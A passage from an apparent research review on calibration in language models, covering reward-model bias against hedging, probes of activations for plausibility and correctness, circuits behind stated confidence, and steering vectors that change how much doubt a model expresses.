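All five models usually scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones. Their accuracy at choosing a correct answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when only the correct answer was hedged.

Fein and colleagues then removed the information about hedging from the reward model's activations. They found a direction $p$ much as Ji and colleagues did, from the difference between the average final-layer activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, scaled to length 1. For each new answer with activations $h$, they subtracted the part that lies along $p$ before the model computed the reward:

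$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The correction reduced the penalty in all five models. It also led the reward model to score plain wording higher when it ranked the plain answers correctly, and hedged wording higher when it ranked them wrongly. Performance on a general benchmark did not fall significantly.

However, this correction aims at factual calibration. Under the ideal order, a correct answer gets a higher reward without a hedge, even if the chatbot was only guessing. Faithful calibration would need a reward that depends on the chatbot's internal confidence.

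### What changes in the trained model

A reward model's bias matters only if training passes it on to the chatbot. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models and found that the base and fine-tuned versions used more hedges than confident phrases, while the version trained with RLHF used more confident phrases than hedges. That fits the theory that RLHF passes on the bias, but the released models may also differ in other ways.

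Leng and colleagues found a similar shift in stated scores. On a set of commonsense questions, models' scores were widely spread before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards. They also say that ordinary preference training made calibration worse in their experiments, but the detailed results don't fully support this. For Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in nine of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics with written reasoning, it dropped from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident at every level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Its average stated confidence would then have been about 0.985 before training and 0.996 after, already so near the maximum that it rose much less than accuracy did.

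The paper's best evidence about cause comes from two training runs that used the same prompts but different reward models. One run used the ordinary reward model, and the other used a version with extra training to favour high stated confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower with the corrected reward model on all six datasets, and on the commonsense questions it was 0.12 instead of 0.22. The reward model's bias therefore caused some of the overconfidence in these runs. But a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, which is unusual, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the overconfidence in ordinary chatbots comes from this bias.

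Training also changes the token probabilities with which stated confidence is compared. Tao and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which includes both instruction tuning and preference training. The table shows results for the four largest.

| Model | Stated ECE, before → after | Token ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.403 → 0.370 | 0.324 → 0.418 |
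| Qwen3 8B | 0.359 → 0.320 | 0.310 → 0.363 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.335 → 0.266 | 0.270 → 0.292 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.324 → 0.264 | 0.253 → 0.269 |

Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved the calibration of all three of their scores, but their figures show that the expected calibration error (ECE) of token probability increased in all six models. Token probability was better calibrated than stated confidence in every base model, but after post-training stated confidence was better calibrated in five of the six. This may help explain why Tian and colleagues found an advantage for stated confidence in models trained on human feedback.

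The improvement in stated confidence seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose instruction-tuned models had a worse ECE for stated confidence than their base models (0.287 against 0.191). Their prompts may explain some of this. The base models saw two worked examples with middling scores, either 5 and 6 or 4 and 5, which could have lowered their own scores from the top of the scale. The instruction-tuned models got format rules in a system prompt. Tao and colleagues used one prompt without examples for every model. Zhang and colleagues also describe their analysis as diagnostic, not causal, so it does not establish what effect instruction tuning had.

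How preference training affects faithfulness remains unclear. A direct test would compare one model's stated confidence with its token probabilities on each question, before and after preference training, with the same prompt and no other training in between. Researchers have also begun to look for circuits that inflate stated confidence, which could show where it diverges from token probabilities.

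## What activations encode about likelihood and correctness

A probe that seems to detect "confidence" in a model's activations may be detecting how plausible an event is, whether the subject is familiar to the model, or whether the model's own answer is right. These don't always coincide. A model's activations might encode that a film release in 1987 is plausible and that the film's title is familiar, even when the model gives the wrong year.

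### How plausible an event is

For *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases that begin the same way but describe different kinds of events. For example, "chilling a drink using" can end with "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) or "yesterday" (inconceivable). People consistently sorted the phrases into these four categories. In other questions about how likely the events were, people rated impossible and inconceivable events equally close to zero, so the categories are not just four levels of probability.

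Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used these items to look for directions in activations that separate the categories. They call them modal difference vectors. For each of $N$ sentence pairs, they took the activations at the final full stop in both sentences, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the results:

$$\bar v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\bigr)$$

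For example, $h_i^{+}$ might come from a probable sentence and $h_i^{-}$ from an impossible one. To classify a new pair of sentences, they computed $h \cdot \bar v$ for each sentence and labelled the one with the higher value as probable. They made a separate vector for each pair of categories and used cross-validation to choose its layer.

The vectors were tested on three other datasets and compared with the total log-probability of each sentence. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors on average separated every pair of categories tested at least as well as sentence probability did. They also outperformed random directions and the main directions along which activations vary in ordinary text. Results for smaller models were mixed, with sentence probability better at separating probable from inconceivable events.

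Sentence probability was systematically misleading for pairs in which the impossible sentence contained a word that fit the topic better. For example, a traveller funding scientific research is only improbable, while a microscope funding it is impossible, but "microscope" is the better fit for the topic. The vectors reliably distinguished the two sentences in such pairs.

Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the vectors capture disagreement between people. They measured each sentence along three of the vectors and fitted a regression to predict what share of people would choose each category. The table shows some of their examples for Gemma 2 9B, all beginning "Someone is about to".

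| Event | People who called it possible | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The predictions from the vectors are off by 0.08 on average and those from sentence probability by 0.37. These examples are hand-picked, and the vector regression used three numbers per sentence while the probability regression used one. But across the full datasets, regressions on three random directions also fitted people's answers less well than the vector regression did, so the extra numbers don't explain the whole advantage.

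The evidence that models use these directions is weaker. When Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards the impossible, it completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with "telescope" or "microscope" instead of "tape measure". They judged the steering by how improbable the new text was under the unsteered model. But text that the steering had simply damaged would also be improbable, and they didn't compare the effect with that of random vectors. They call this evidence preliminary.

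A modal difference vector describes how likely the event in a sentence is, not how certain the model is about its own answer. A model can judge an event, such as someone cleaning a cloud, to be very unlikely and be completely confident in that judgment.

### How activations represent hedging words

An activation direction that runs from improbable to probable events might also represent the meanings of "unlikely" and "likely", but there is very little research on how activations represent estimative words. Sileo and Moens use "probing" in their title, but they tested outputs and fine-tuned models. Petridis and colleagues refer to an internal representation of probability language, but their number-to-word test used only outputs.

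In the closest work, *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B short stories about an object hidden in one of three boxes. The model should write that the object "is" in a box if the story rules out the other two, and that it "might" be there if the story rules out only one. They used a transcoder, a substitute network that breaks a layer's computation into many features, to find features that were more active in the uncertain stories and pushed the output towards "might" or "could".

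Strengthening 20 of these features corrected 32 of 34 answers that should have had a hedge and didn't. Suppressing them removed the hedges from nearly all correctly hedged answers, while suppressing random features changed little. The same features made the model answer "I don't know" more often but hardly affected its numerical scores. Only 1 of 241 overconfident scores fell below the maximum of 5.

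This is good evidence that one small model has features that cause it to hedge. However, the experiment compares only two levels, certain and uncertain, so it can't show whether activations place "unlikely", "likely" and "almost certain" in order. Another limitation is that the uncertainty comes from a gap in the story, not in the model's memory.

Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025) offer weaker evidence in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*. They compared activations for prompts that selected "must" or "might" in three small models and found that the distance between them grew from layer to layer. But the prompts in each pair also ended in different option letters, "A" and "B", and they measured the activations at that last position. Residual-stream vectors also usually get longer with depth, which would increase the distance regardless of what the prompts meant.

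### Whether the model knows the subject

The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs but assert only what they know. Someone who knows a cyclist's country but not their town can still say "Australia". The speaker makes a safer claim instead of hedging a risky one with "probably". In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether language models do the same.

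The researchers took facts about people, companies and products from Wikipedia and made a second version of each, replacing the real name with an invented one of a similar background. They used the Pythia models because the training text is public, which let them check how often a sample of the names occurred in it. The real names had medians of 112 to 1,989 occurrences, depending on the type of fact, and the invented names had medians of 0 to 2.

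One probe used the activations at the end of a name to predict whether the name was real. Its AUROC was above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters, and it worked best just before the middle layers. Another probe used the activations just before the answer to predict whether the answer would be specific, such as "Victoria", or general, such as "a region in Australia". It was no better than chance in the early layers but became accurate in later ones.

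The models still gave specific answers about invented people. Srinivas and colleagues then compared the probabilities of ready-made answers, to check that the models hadn't given specific answers just because of an unlucky first word. The smaller models assigned higher probability to correct general answers, but the larger ones assigned higher probability to specific answers, even when these were wrong.

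Srinivas and colleagues conclude that the models have the information needed for a cautious answer but no policy for acting on it. That is plausible, though Pythia models were trained only to continue text, and in encyclopedia text a specific place usually follows "was born in". Nothing in their training rewarded caution. Also, the probe for names measures familiarity rather than knowledge of a particular fact. A cyclist's name could have appeared 500 times in the training data without his birthplace ever appearing.

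*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) comes closer to testing knowledge of facts, and it uses newer models. Its probes read a model's activations before the model writes anything and separate questions the model can answer from those it got wrong in all eight attempts. The AUROC was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Question length and the popularity of the subject gave at most 0.60. The test left out questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, where a graded hedge would be most useful.

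### Whether the answer is right

Work on whether models can predict their own errors goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters using two measures. P(True) is the probability a model gives to its own answer being true when shown that answer. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the researchers fine-tuned the model with an extra output that predicted, from the question alone, how often it would answer correctly.

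A model trained to predict P(IK) on trivia could also partly tell which arithmetic and coding questions it would get right, though it was poorly calibrated on them. Its P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source. Kadavath and colleagues also raised an objection that still applies to most probes: the model may have learned how hard a question is in general, not whether it knows the answer. They compared two about equally capable models with different training data, and each was slightly better at predicting its own performance than the other's.

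Sarfati and colleagues applied a probe to forecasting in July 2026. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, reads news articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and a probability. The probe reads layer 21 across the prompt and the reasoning. If $X$ holds one row of activations for each of $N$ tokens, the probe first computes

$$\phi(X) = \frac{1}{N}(XL)^{\top}(XR)$$

where $L$ and $R$ are learned matrices that compress each row. The result records which patterns tend to occur together across the text, and a weighted sum of its entries gives the estimated chance that the forecast is correct.

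On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 0.756 and 0.758. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5, but values above 0.5 were too high. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time.

This pattern points to a distorted scale more than to missing information, because stretching the scale changes ECE but not AUROC. Suppose half of a set of forecasts are stated at 0.93 and half at 0.75, and their success rates are 0.70 and 0.44, as above. The ECE is 0.27 and the AUROC is about 0.63. Replacing each stated number with its success rate lowers the ECE to 0 and leaves the AUROC at 0.63. If the stated numbers had lacked information about which forecasts were right, this conversion could not have added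 it, and a probe that found that information would have had a higher AUROC.

The two scores could contain different information despite their equal AUROCs, since each could identify errors that the other misses. The ECE comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on forecasts already marked right or wrong. It would be fairer to compare the probe with stated confidence after a correction fitted to the same data. Sarfati and colleagues did this in a test on competition mathematics, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The corrected scores had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), though the probe had the higher AUROC.

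In other models, the scale is only part of the problem. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. The advantage remained after the researchers removed forecasts whose reasoning had already stated a probability. GLM-4.7-Flash showed a similar gap, but it was no longer statistically clear after they removed forecasts whose reasoning revealed the answer.

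Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a more extreme distortion. They asked a small Qwen3 model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises, and it always answered yes, although half the conclusions were invalid. A probe of its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.89, even though the score for "yes" was always higher. Moving the cut-off on this difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using activations. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 above that of the output scores.

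### What a probe cannot show

Researchers train a probe with labels that the model is not given. A correctness probe is fitted to thousands of marked answers and learns that certain activations go with a 70% success rate, so the calibration comes from the probe's training. It is therefore too strong to say that a forecasting model "knows" the 70% and reports 93% instead. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusal, which the model itself determines and its activations must therefore encode, from correctness, which also depends on the world and which the model need not represent. In that study, activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points at most over features of the prompt.

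Activations can also improve only slightly on predictions made from a model's output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.03 for one model and 0.06 for another on multiple-choice questions. On another task, where predictions from the output were already nearly perfect, the increase was less than 0.005.

A probe may also be detecting how difficult the question is. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that most studies that predict the success of a model's reasoning from its activations don't control for difficulty, even though activations encode it. In the forecasting study, probes that used only the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76. These probes give every forecast for the same question the same score, so they can't be distinguishing between answers to one question. They could partly be detecting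 whether the articles contain the answer. Suppose the articles do so for a tenth of the questions, and the model is right 90% of the time on those and 30% on the rest, roughly the rates that Sarfati and colleagues observed. A probe that detected only whether the articles contain the answer would then have an AUROC of about 0.62.

Comparing different answers to the same question removes this problem. In the film example, a probe that measures only difficulty would give "1987" and "1989" the same score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison early in a model's reasoning. Once the baseline included question difficulty, activations added little across questions. They still separated right from wrong answers to the same question, so some probes detect more than difficulty.

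Features of the visible text can also explain a probe's success. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of checking them, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, matched or beat the probes, and wrong answers were often fragments.

The main studies guarded against different errors:

| Study | What the probe predicts | Controls and comparisons |
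|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | Plausibility of an event | Sentence probability, random directions, misleading sentence pairs |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Real or invented name | Similar invented names, counts in the training text |
| *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* | Known or unknown answer | Question length, popularity, shuffled labels |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Chance of answering correctly | Two models with different training data |
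| Sarfati and colleagues | Correct forecast or solution | Shuffled labels, length of reasoning and removal of leaked answers, in the GLM tests; random labels and shuffled activations in mathematics |
| Villuri and colleagues | Valid conclusion | New logical structures, word overlap, missing premises, output scores |

None of these controls shows that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tested this for a probe that predicts how difficult a problem is for a model. Steering changed the probe's reading but not the length of the model's reasoning. A correctness signal could likewise be present in the activations without affecting the model's hedges. To test for this, researchers can measure the angle between the directions for accuracy and stated confidence, or alter the activations just after an answer and see whether the model's stated confidence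 changes.

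## How a model computes the confidence it states

When asked how sure it is of an answer, a model might compute its confidence at that point, or it might retrieve an estimate that it stored while processing the answer. The confidence score it gives might simply repeat the answer's token probabilities, or it might draw on a broader assessment of how well the answer fits the question. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tried to settle both questions by altering a model's activations while it was producing a score.

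Users seldom ask a model for a confidence score. If the model estimates its confidence only when asked, the hedging words in its ordinary answers may not reflect any estimate.

### Where Gemma stores its confidence

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers, and factual questions from TriviaQA. The researchers collected the model's short answers, then put each question and answer into a new prompt. After the answer, they added a line break and asked the model to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt gave each class a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for "Highly likely", and ended with "Confidence:" so that the model's next word was its choice.

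Attention in a transformer lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. At the newline after the answer, Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the request for a score, so an estimate stored there can't be a response to that request. If Gemma estimates its confidence only on request, it should do so later, for example at the final colon.

The researchers first steered at the newline. To make the steering vector, they averaged the newline's activations over 25 answers with the highest stated confidence and subtracted the average over 25 with the lowest. Adding the vector at the newline raised Gemma's stated confidence and subtracting it lowered it, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering at the token just after the newline had no effect. All 50 answers used to make the vector were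 correct, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

Patching copies activations from a normal run into a damaged one to see what they restore. Replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other answers reduced Gemma's confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's normal activations at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's recovered none. Restoring the final colon's in late layers recovered almost all of it, as expected, since the model's output comes directly from that position.

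Swapping replaces the newline's activations on one question with those from another. Using activations from a low-confidence question lowered the score on a high-confidence one, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had smaller effects, so the disruption from inserting another question's activations doesn't explain the result. The question and answer in the prompt never changed, so these results are good evidence that the newline carries information about confidence.

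Attention blocking stops one position from drawing on another, so it shows which way information travels. For this test, the researchers used a short prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked connection | Scores that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Newline drawing on the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon drawing on the newline | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon drawing on the question and answer | About 10% | – |
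| Final colon drawing on the token after the newline (control) | About 10% | – |

Together, the experiments suggest that Gemma moves information about its confidence from the answer tokens to the newline at about layers 21 to 28, and then to the final colon at about layers 30 to 36.

This route carries only part of the signal. In the longer prompt with ten classes, blocking the direct connection from newline to colon had no effect, probably because the information could pass through the hundred or more tokens in between. Blocking every later position from drawing on the answer changed 70% of scores. When only the newline could draw on it, 40% still changed, so many scores also depended on other routes.

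The blocking experiments show that the final colon takes little information directly from the question and answer. Kumaran and colleagues say the experiments rule out confidence computed on request, but in the longer prompt, the tokens of the request could also take information from the answer and contribute to the estimate. The researchers themselves describe stored confidence as the main route, not the only one.

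The prompt began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given earlier, which may have encouraged it to assess that answer. The experiments therefore show that Gemma can estimate its confidence before anyone requests a score, but not that it does so in every conversation. The stronger steering also pushed activations slightly outside their natural range by one of the paper's own measures, although the paper says that its interventions kept them within it. Equally large changes at the token after the newline had no effect on the score, which is better evidence that the size of the changes alone did not produce the results.

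### More than token probability

To test what the stored signal contains, the researchers summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their average, their minimum and the value for the first token. A regression on all six explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 explained another 38%. (This is the gain over token probability. In a separate analysis, the newline's activations alone explained about 75% of the variance.)

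Steering and patching at the position just before the answer gave similar evidence, since neither affected stated confidence. Gemma computes the probability of the first answer token at that position, so a score that simply repeated token probability might depend on it.

These results are hard to explain if the score only repeats token probability. But the regression compares six numbers with the thousands in an activation vector, and layer 40 comes after the layers where altering the newline had the most effect on the score. Some of the 38% may therefore be information that Gemma never uses to choose its score. The six summaries also leave out sampling consistency and semantic entropy, so the newline could still encode how likely other answers were relative to the chosen one, which the probability of a single wording measures poorly.

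Gemma's stated confidence reflects more than the average log-probability of its answer, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the log-probability.

Despite its problems with wording, token probability can be a useful measure of confidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images on simple visual choices, such as which of two patches had higher contrast. They measured the difference between the two options' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Among images of equal difficulty, choices with a larger difference were more often right. As the images became easier, the difference grew for correct choices and shrank for wrong ones. An ideal observer with noisy perception would show the same pattern,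 because it gets an easy image wrong only when noise pushes its perception just past the boundary between the two answers. On complex visual reasoning, the difference still predicted correctness, but the full pattern disappeared. Each choice had only two fixed answers, which avoided the problem of different wordings.

### Other prompts and models

The newline had the same role when Gemma gave a score from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It also had this role in Qwen 2.5 7B, although steering had less effect there.

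Results were more mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Patching and swapping activations at the newline still changed its stated confidence, but replacing them with an average had no effect, whereas in Gemma this had partly disrupted the scores. Probes found information about Magistral's confidence throughout its reasoning, increasing towards the end, so the model could probably get that information from its reasoning instead of from the newline. About 92% of Magistral's scores were already "Almost certain", which left little room to raise them.

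### A circuit that raises stated confidence

A stored estimate doesn't explain why models so often state high confidence in wrong answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in two 3-billion-parameter models, one from Qwen2.5 and one from Llama 3.2. Each model answered a question and then gave a confidence score from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second version of the conversation in which the true answer replaced the model's own. In the film example, "1987" would become "1989", still presented as the model's reply. They then measured the model's preference for high scores just before it wrote one:

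$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{H}} z_c - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{L}} z_c$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of the number $c$, $\mathcal{H}$ contains six high scores from 70 to 99, and $\mathcal{L}$ contains six low scores from 0 to 30. If the high scores' logits average 12 and the low scores' logits average 4, $L$ is 8. Subtracting the low scores' average removes any change that affects all the logits equally. On obscure factual questions from PopQA, changes in $L$ correlated with changes in the stated score at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

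Zhao and colleagues then selected the questions on which the true answer sharply lowered $L$, meaning the model was more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference on these questions. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect, and keeping more raised this to above 85%. Removing those connections from the full model cut $L$ by 74 to 79%.

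Most of the components with a causal effect were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, almost all of the most important ones were MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. MLP blocks are the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. In Llama, a single attention head in layer 14 had the largest effect. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on two other question sets. But the circuit depended partly on the wording of the request. When the researchers rephrased the request, six to eight of the ten components stayed the same.

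The name of the method, truth injection, might suggest that the circuit responds to whether an answer is true. A control experiment on Qwen shows otherwise:

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Average change in $L$ |
|---|---|
| True answer | −8.50 |
| Another name for the true answer | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Distractor of matching length | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's answer with a wrong one lowered the preference for high scores about as much as replacing it with the true one did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is true. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also links stated confidence to commitment. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical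 answers from a user.

That difference in who supplied the answer can't explain Zhao and colleagues' result, because their replacements also appeared as the model's own replies. A simpler possibility is that the model assigned a much lower probability to the replacements than to the answer it chose. This would fit the weak link to token probability in Gemma, since Kumaran and colleagues studied only answers the model had chosen, which excluded such unlikely ones. Zhao and colleagues didn't separate an answer's probability from the model's commitment to it.

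The circuit is also only part of how the model estimates confidence. On questions where the true answer raised $L$, the same method found a circuit that shared none of its top ten components with the original. These small models may therefore have other components that respond to correct answers, at least on some questions.

### Better calibration or less information

Zhao and colleagues used their circuit to correct the models' scores. They either replaced the activations of the top ten components with an average or subtracted a vector that pushed the scores up. The answers stayed the same because the change applied only while the model was giving its score. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, where the improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) was largest.

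| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Replacing activations with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

An ECE of 0.02 looks excellent, but the Brier score of 0.161 almost matches the 0.16 of the earlier imaginary model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% confidence. To see whether the corrected scores are any more informative, it helps to split the Brier score into its parts. For confidence scores $c$ with average $\bar c$, outcomes $y$ and accuracy $a$:

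$$\mathrm{Brier} = (\bar c - a)^2 + a(1-a) + \mathrm{Var}(c) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c, y)$$

The scores before the intervention give a rough estimate of Llama's accuracy. If the model was overconfident at every level, the ECE of 0.570 is the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy. The first term is then $0.570^2 = 0.325$, which leaves 0.170 for the others. If its confidence varied little and was hardly higher for right answers, $a(1-a)$ was close to 0.17, so the accuracy $a$ was about 20%.

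At strength 0.6, the first term is close to zero, and the Brier score of 0.161 is close to $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. When scores are perfectly calibrated, the covariance equals the variance, so the formula reduces to $a(1-a) - \mathrm{Var}(c)$. With a Brier score of 0.161 at 20% accuracy, the scores can therefore vary very little with correctness.

This estimate depends heavily on the accuracy. At 22% accuracy, calibrated scores could still have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues don't report an AUROC, which would measure how well the corrected scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Their results support the claim that the intervention lowers an inflated average score, but not that it makes the model better at recognising its errors.

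The results were more encouraging at the intermediate strength of 0.5, where the Brier score was 0.146. This is lower than a constant confidence would give at 20% accuracy, so the confidence scores probably still carried useful information. Increasing the strength to 0.6 improved the ECE but worsened the Brier score, which suggests that some of this information was lost. Someone who chose the strength by ECE alone would miss this loss.

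On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, Qwen's Brier score fell only from 0.310 to 0.263 at the best strength, still worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50%.

Platt scaling, a simpler correction, can also lower ECE without changing the model's activations. It uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve that converts stated scores into probabilities. On PopQA, it reduced Llama's ECE to 0.008. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a complement to such corrections.

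The larger Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern. Nine of its top ten components were the same on two sets of questions, and steering reduced its ECE from 0.647 to 0.068 on PopQA. The paper gives no Brier scores for this model, so it isn't clear whether the corrected scores still distinguished between answers.

### From requested scores to spontaneous hedges

Stated scores and hedges could both depend on the same internal estimate, but neither set of experiments tested this. Kumaran and colleagues checked that the answers they used contained no hedges. Gemma did choose between words such as "Likely" and "Almost certain", but the prompt supplied the words and the probability range for each.

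Word order also limits which hedges can reflect the confidence estimate that Gemma stored at the newline after its answer. In "Probably 1987", the model writes "probably" before it reaches that newline, so the stored estimate could only influence a later remark, such as "but I'm not sure". A hedge at the start would have to depend on information available before the answer. Models do seem to have some such information, since *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence scores requested before an answer were usually only modestly worse than scores requested afterwards. But steering just before the answer didn't change Gemma's later score, so the estimates made before and after an answer may come from different activations.

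*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the same internal signal affects both the confidence score a model gives when asked and the wording it chooses unprompted. The researchers interrupted three 32-billion-parameter models whenever their written reasoning reached a possible answer, and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 9. They computed a steering vector from the difference between activations for high and low scores, then applied it in reasoning that contained no request for a score.

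Steering towards low confidence made the models more likely to continue with words such as "Wait" or "But", and steering towards high confidence had the opposite effect. In Olmo 3 32B, low-confidence steering raised the probability of such a word by 0.36, and high-confidence steering lowered it by 0.22. A vector that separated final answers from earlier ones had a similar effect on these words but changed the stated scores much less than confidence steering did.

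The vector also seemed to change how the models phrased their answers. With positive steering they typically repeated an answer or worded it more confidently, and with negative steering they hedged or abandoned it. Cheng and colleagues show this only through examples and don't count the hedges. In one example, the original text and the more confident version both contain "I think". They differ mainly in what follows, since the original goes on to question its answer and the steered version accepts it.

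*The Value Axis* (2026) found that steering Qwen3 along a direction representing whether the model is on the right track changed how often it predicted that a partly finished mathematics solution would succeed. The effect reversed when the question was asked the other way round, so the steering wasn't simply making the model say yes.

Other evidence suggests that a model's hedging words and its numerical confidence scores are partly separate. In the earlier experiment by Mazzaccara and colleagues, strengthening features in Qwen3-4B that produced "might" and "I don't know" hardly changed its numerical scores. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the directions for calibration and for stated confidence were orthogonal in three models, so a change along one needn't affect the other. Hedging words could depend on either direction,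 both or neither.

Researchers could directly test whether the stored estimate affects spontaneous hedges as well as requested scores. They would swap the newline activations of a confident and an unconfident answer, let the model continue without asking for a score, and check whether the swap changed how often it added "but I'm not sure". They could also remove Zhao and colleagues' circuit and count hedges in ordinary answers to see whether the components that inflate scores also suppress expressions of doubt.

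## Directions that control how much doubt a model expresses

Steering can change how much a model hedges, as well as the confidence scores it gives when asked. Ji and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that makes answers more or less hesitant, and used it to make expressed doubt match semantic entropy more closely. Miao and Ungar used a similar method to bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. Both studies show that researchers can control how much certainty a model expresses. It is harder to establish whether models use the same directions to report their internal confidence.

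### Finding the direction

Ji and colleagues worked with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on factual questions from TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open (derived from Natural Questions). They told each model to answer in one sentence and to hedge precisely if it was uncertain. They sampled several answers per question, used a larger Llama model to score how much doubt each answer expressed from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores for each question.

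They then read the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. For each layer, they took the difference of averages described earlier, between a set $U$ of questions with high doubt scores and a set $C$ with low scores, and scaled it to length 1:

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U} h(x) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} h(x), \qquad r = \frac{\hat r}{\lVert \hat r \rVert}$$

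They steered the models by adding $\alpha r$ to the activations at every token in the middle and later layers (15 to 31 in Llama). A positive $\alpha$ raised expressed doubt in all three models, and a negative one lowered it. The direction found on TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets.

A language model judge had both selected the questions and scored the results, so the direction might have captured some other property that the judge scored as doubt. To check this, the researchers instead chose questions by how closely their answers resembled phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure, but". The resulting direction had the same effect on Llama's answers to TriviaQA.

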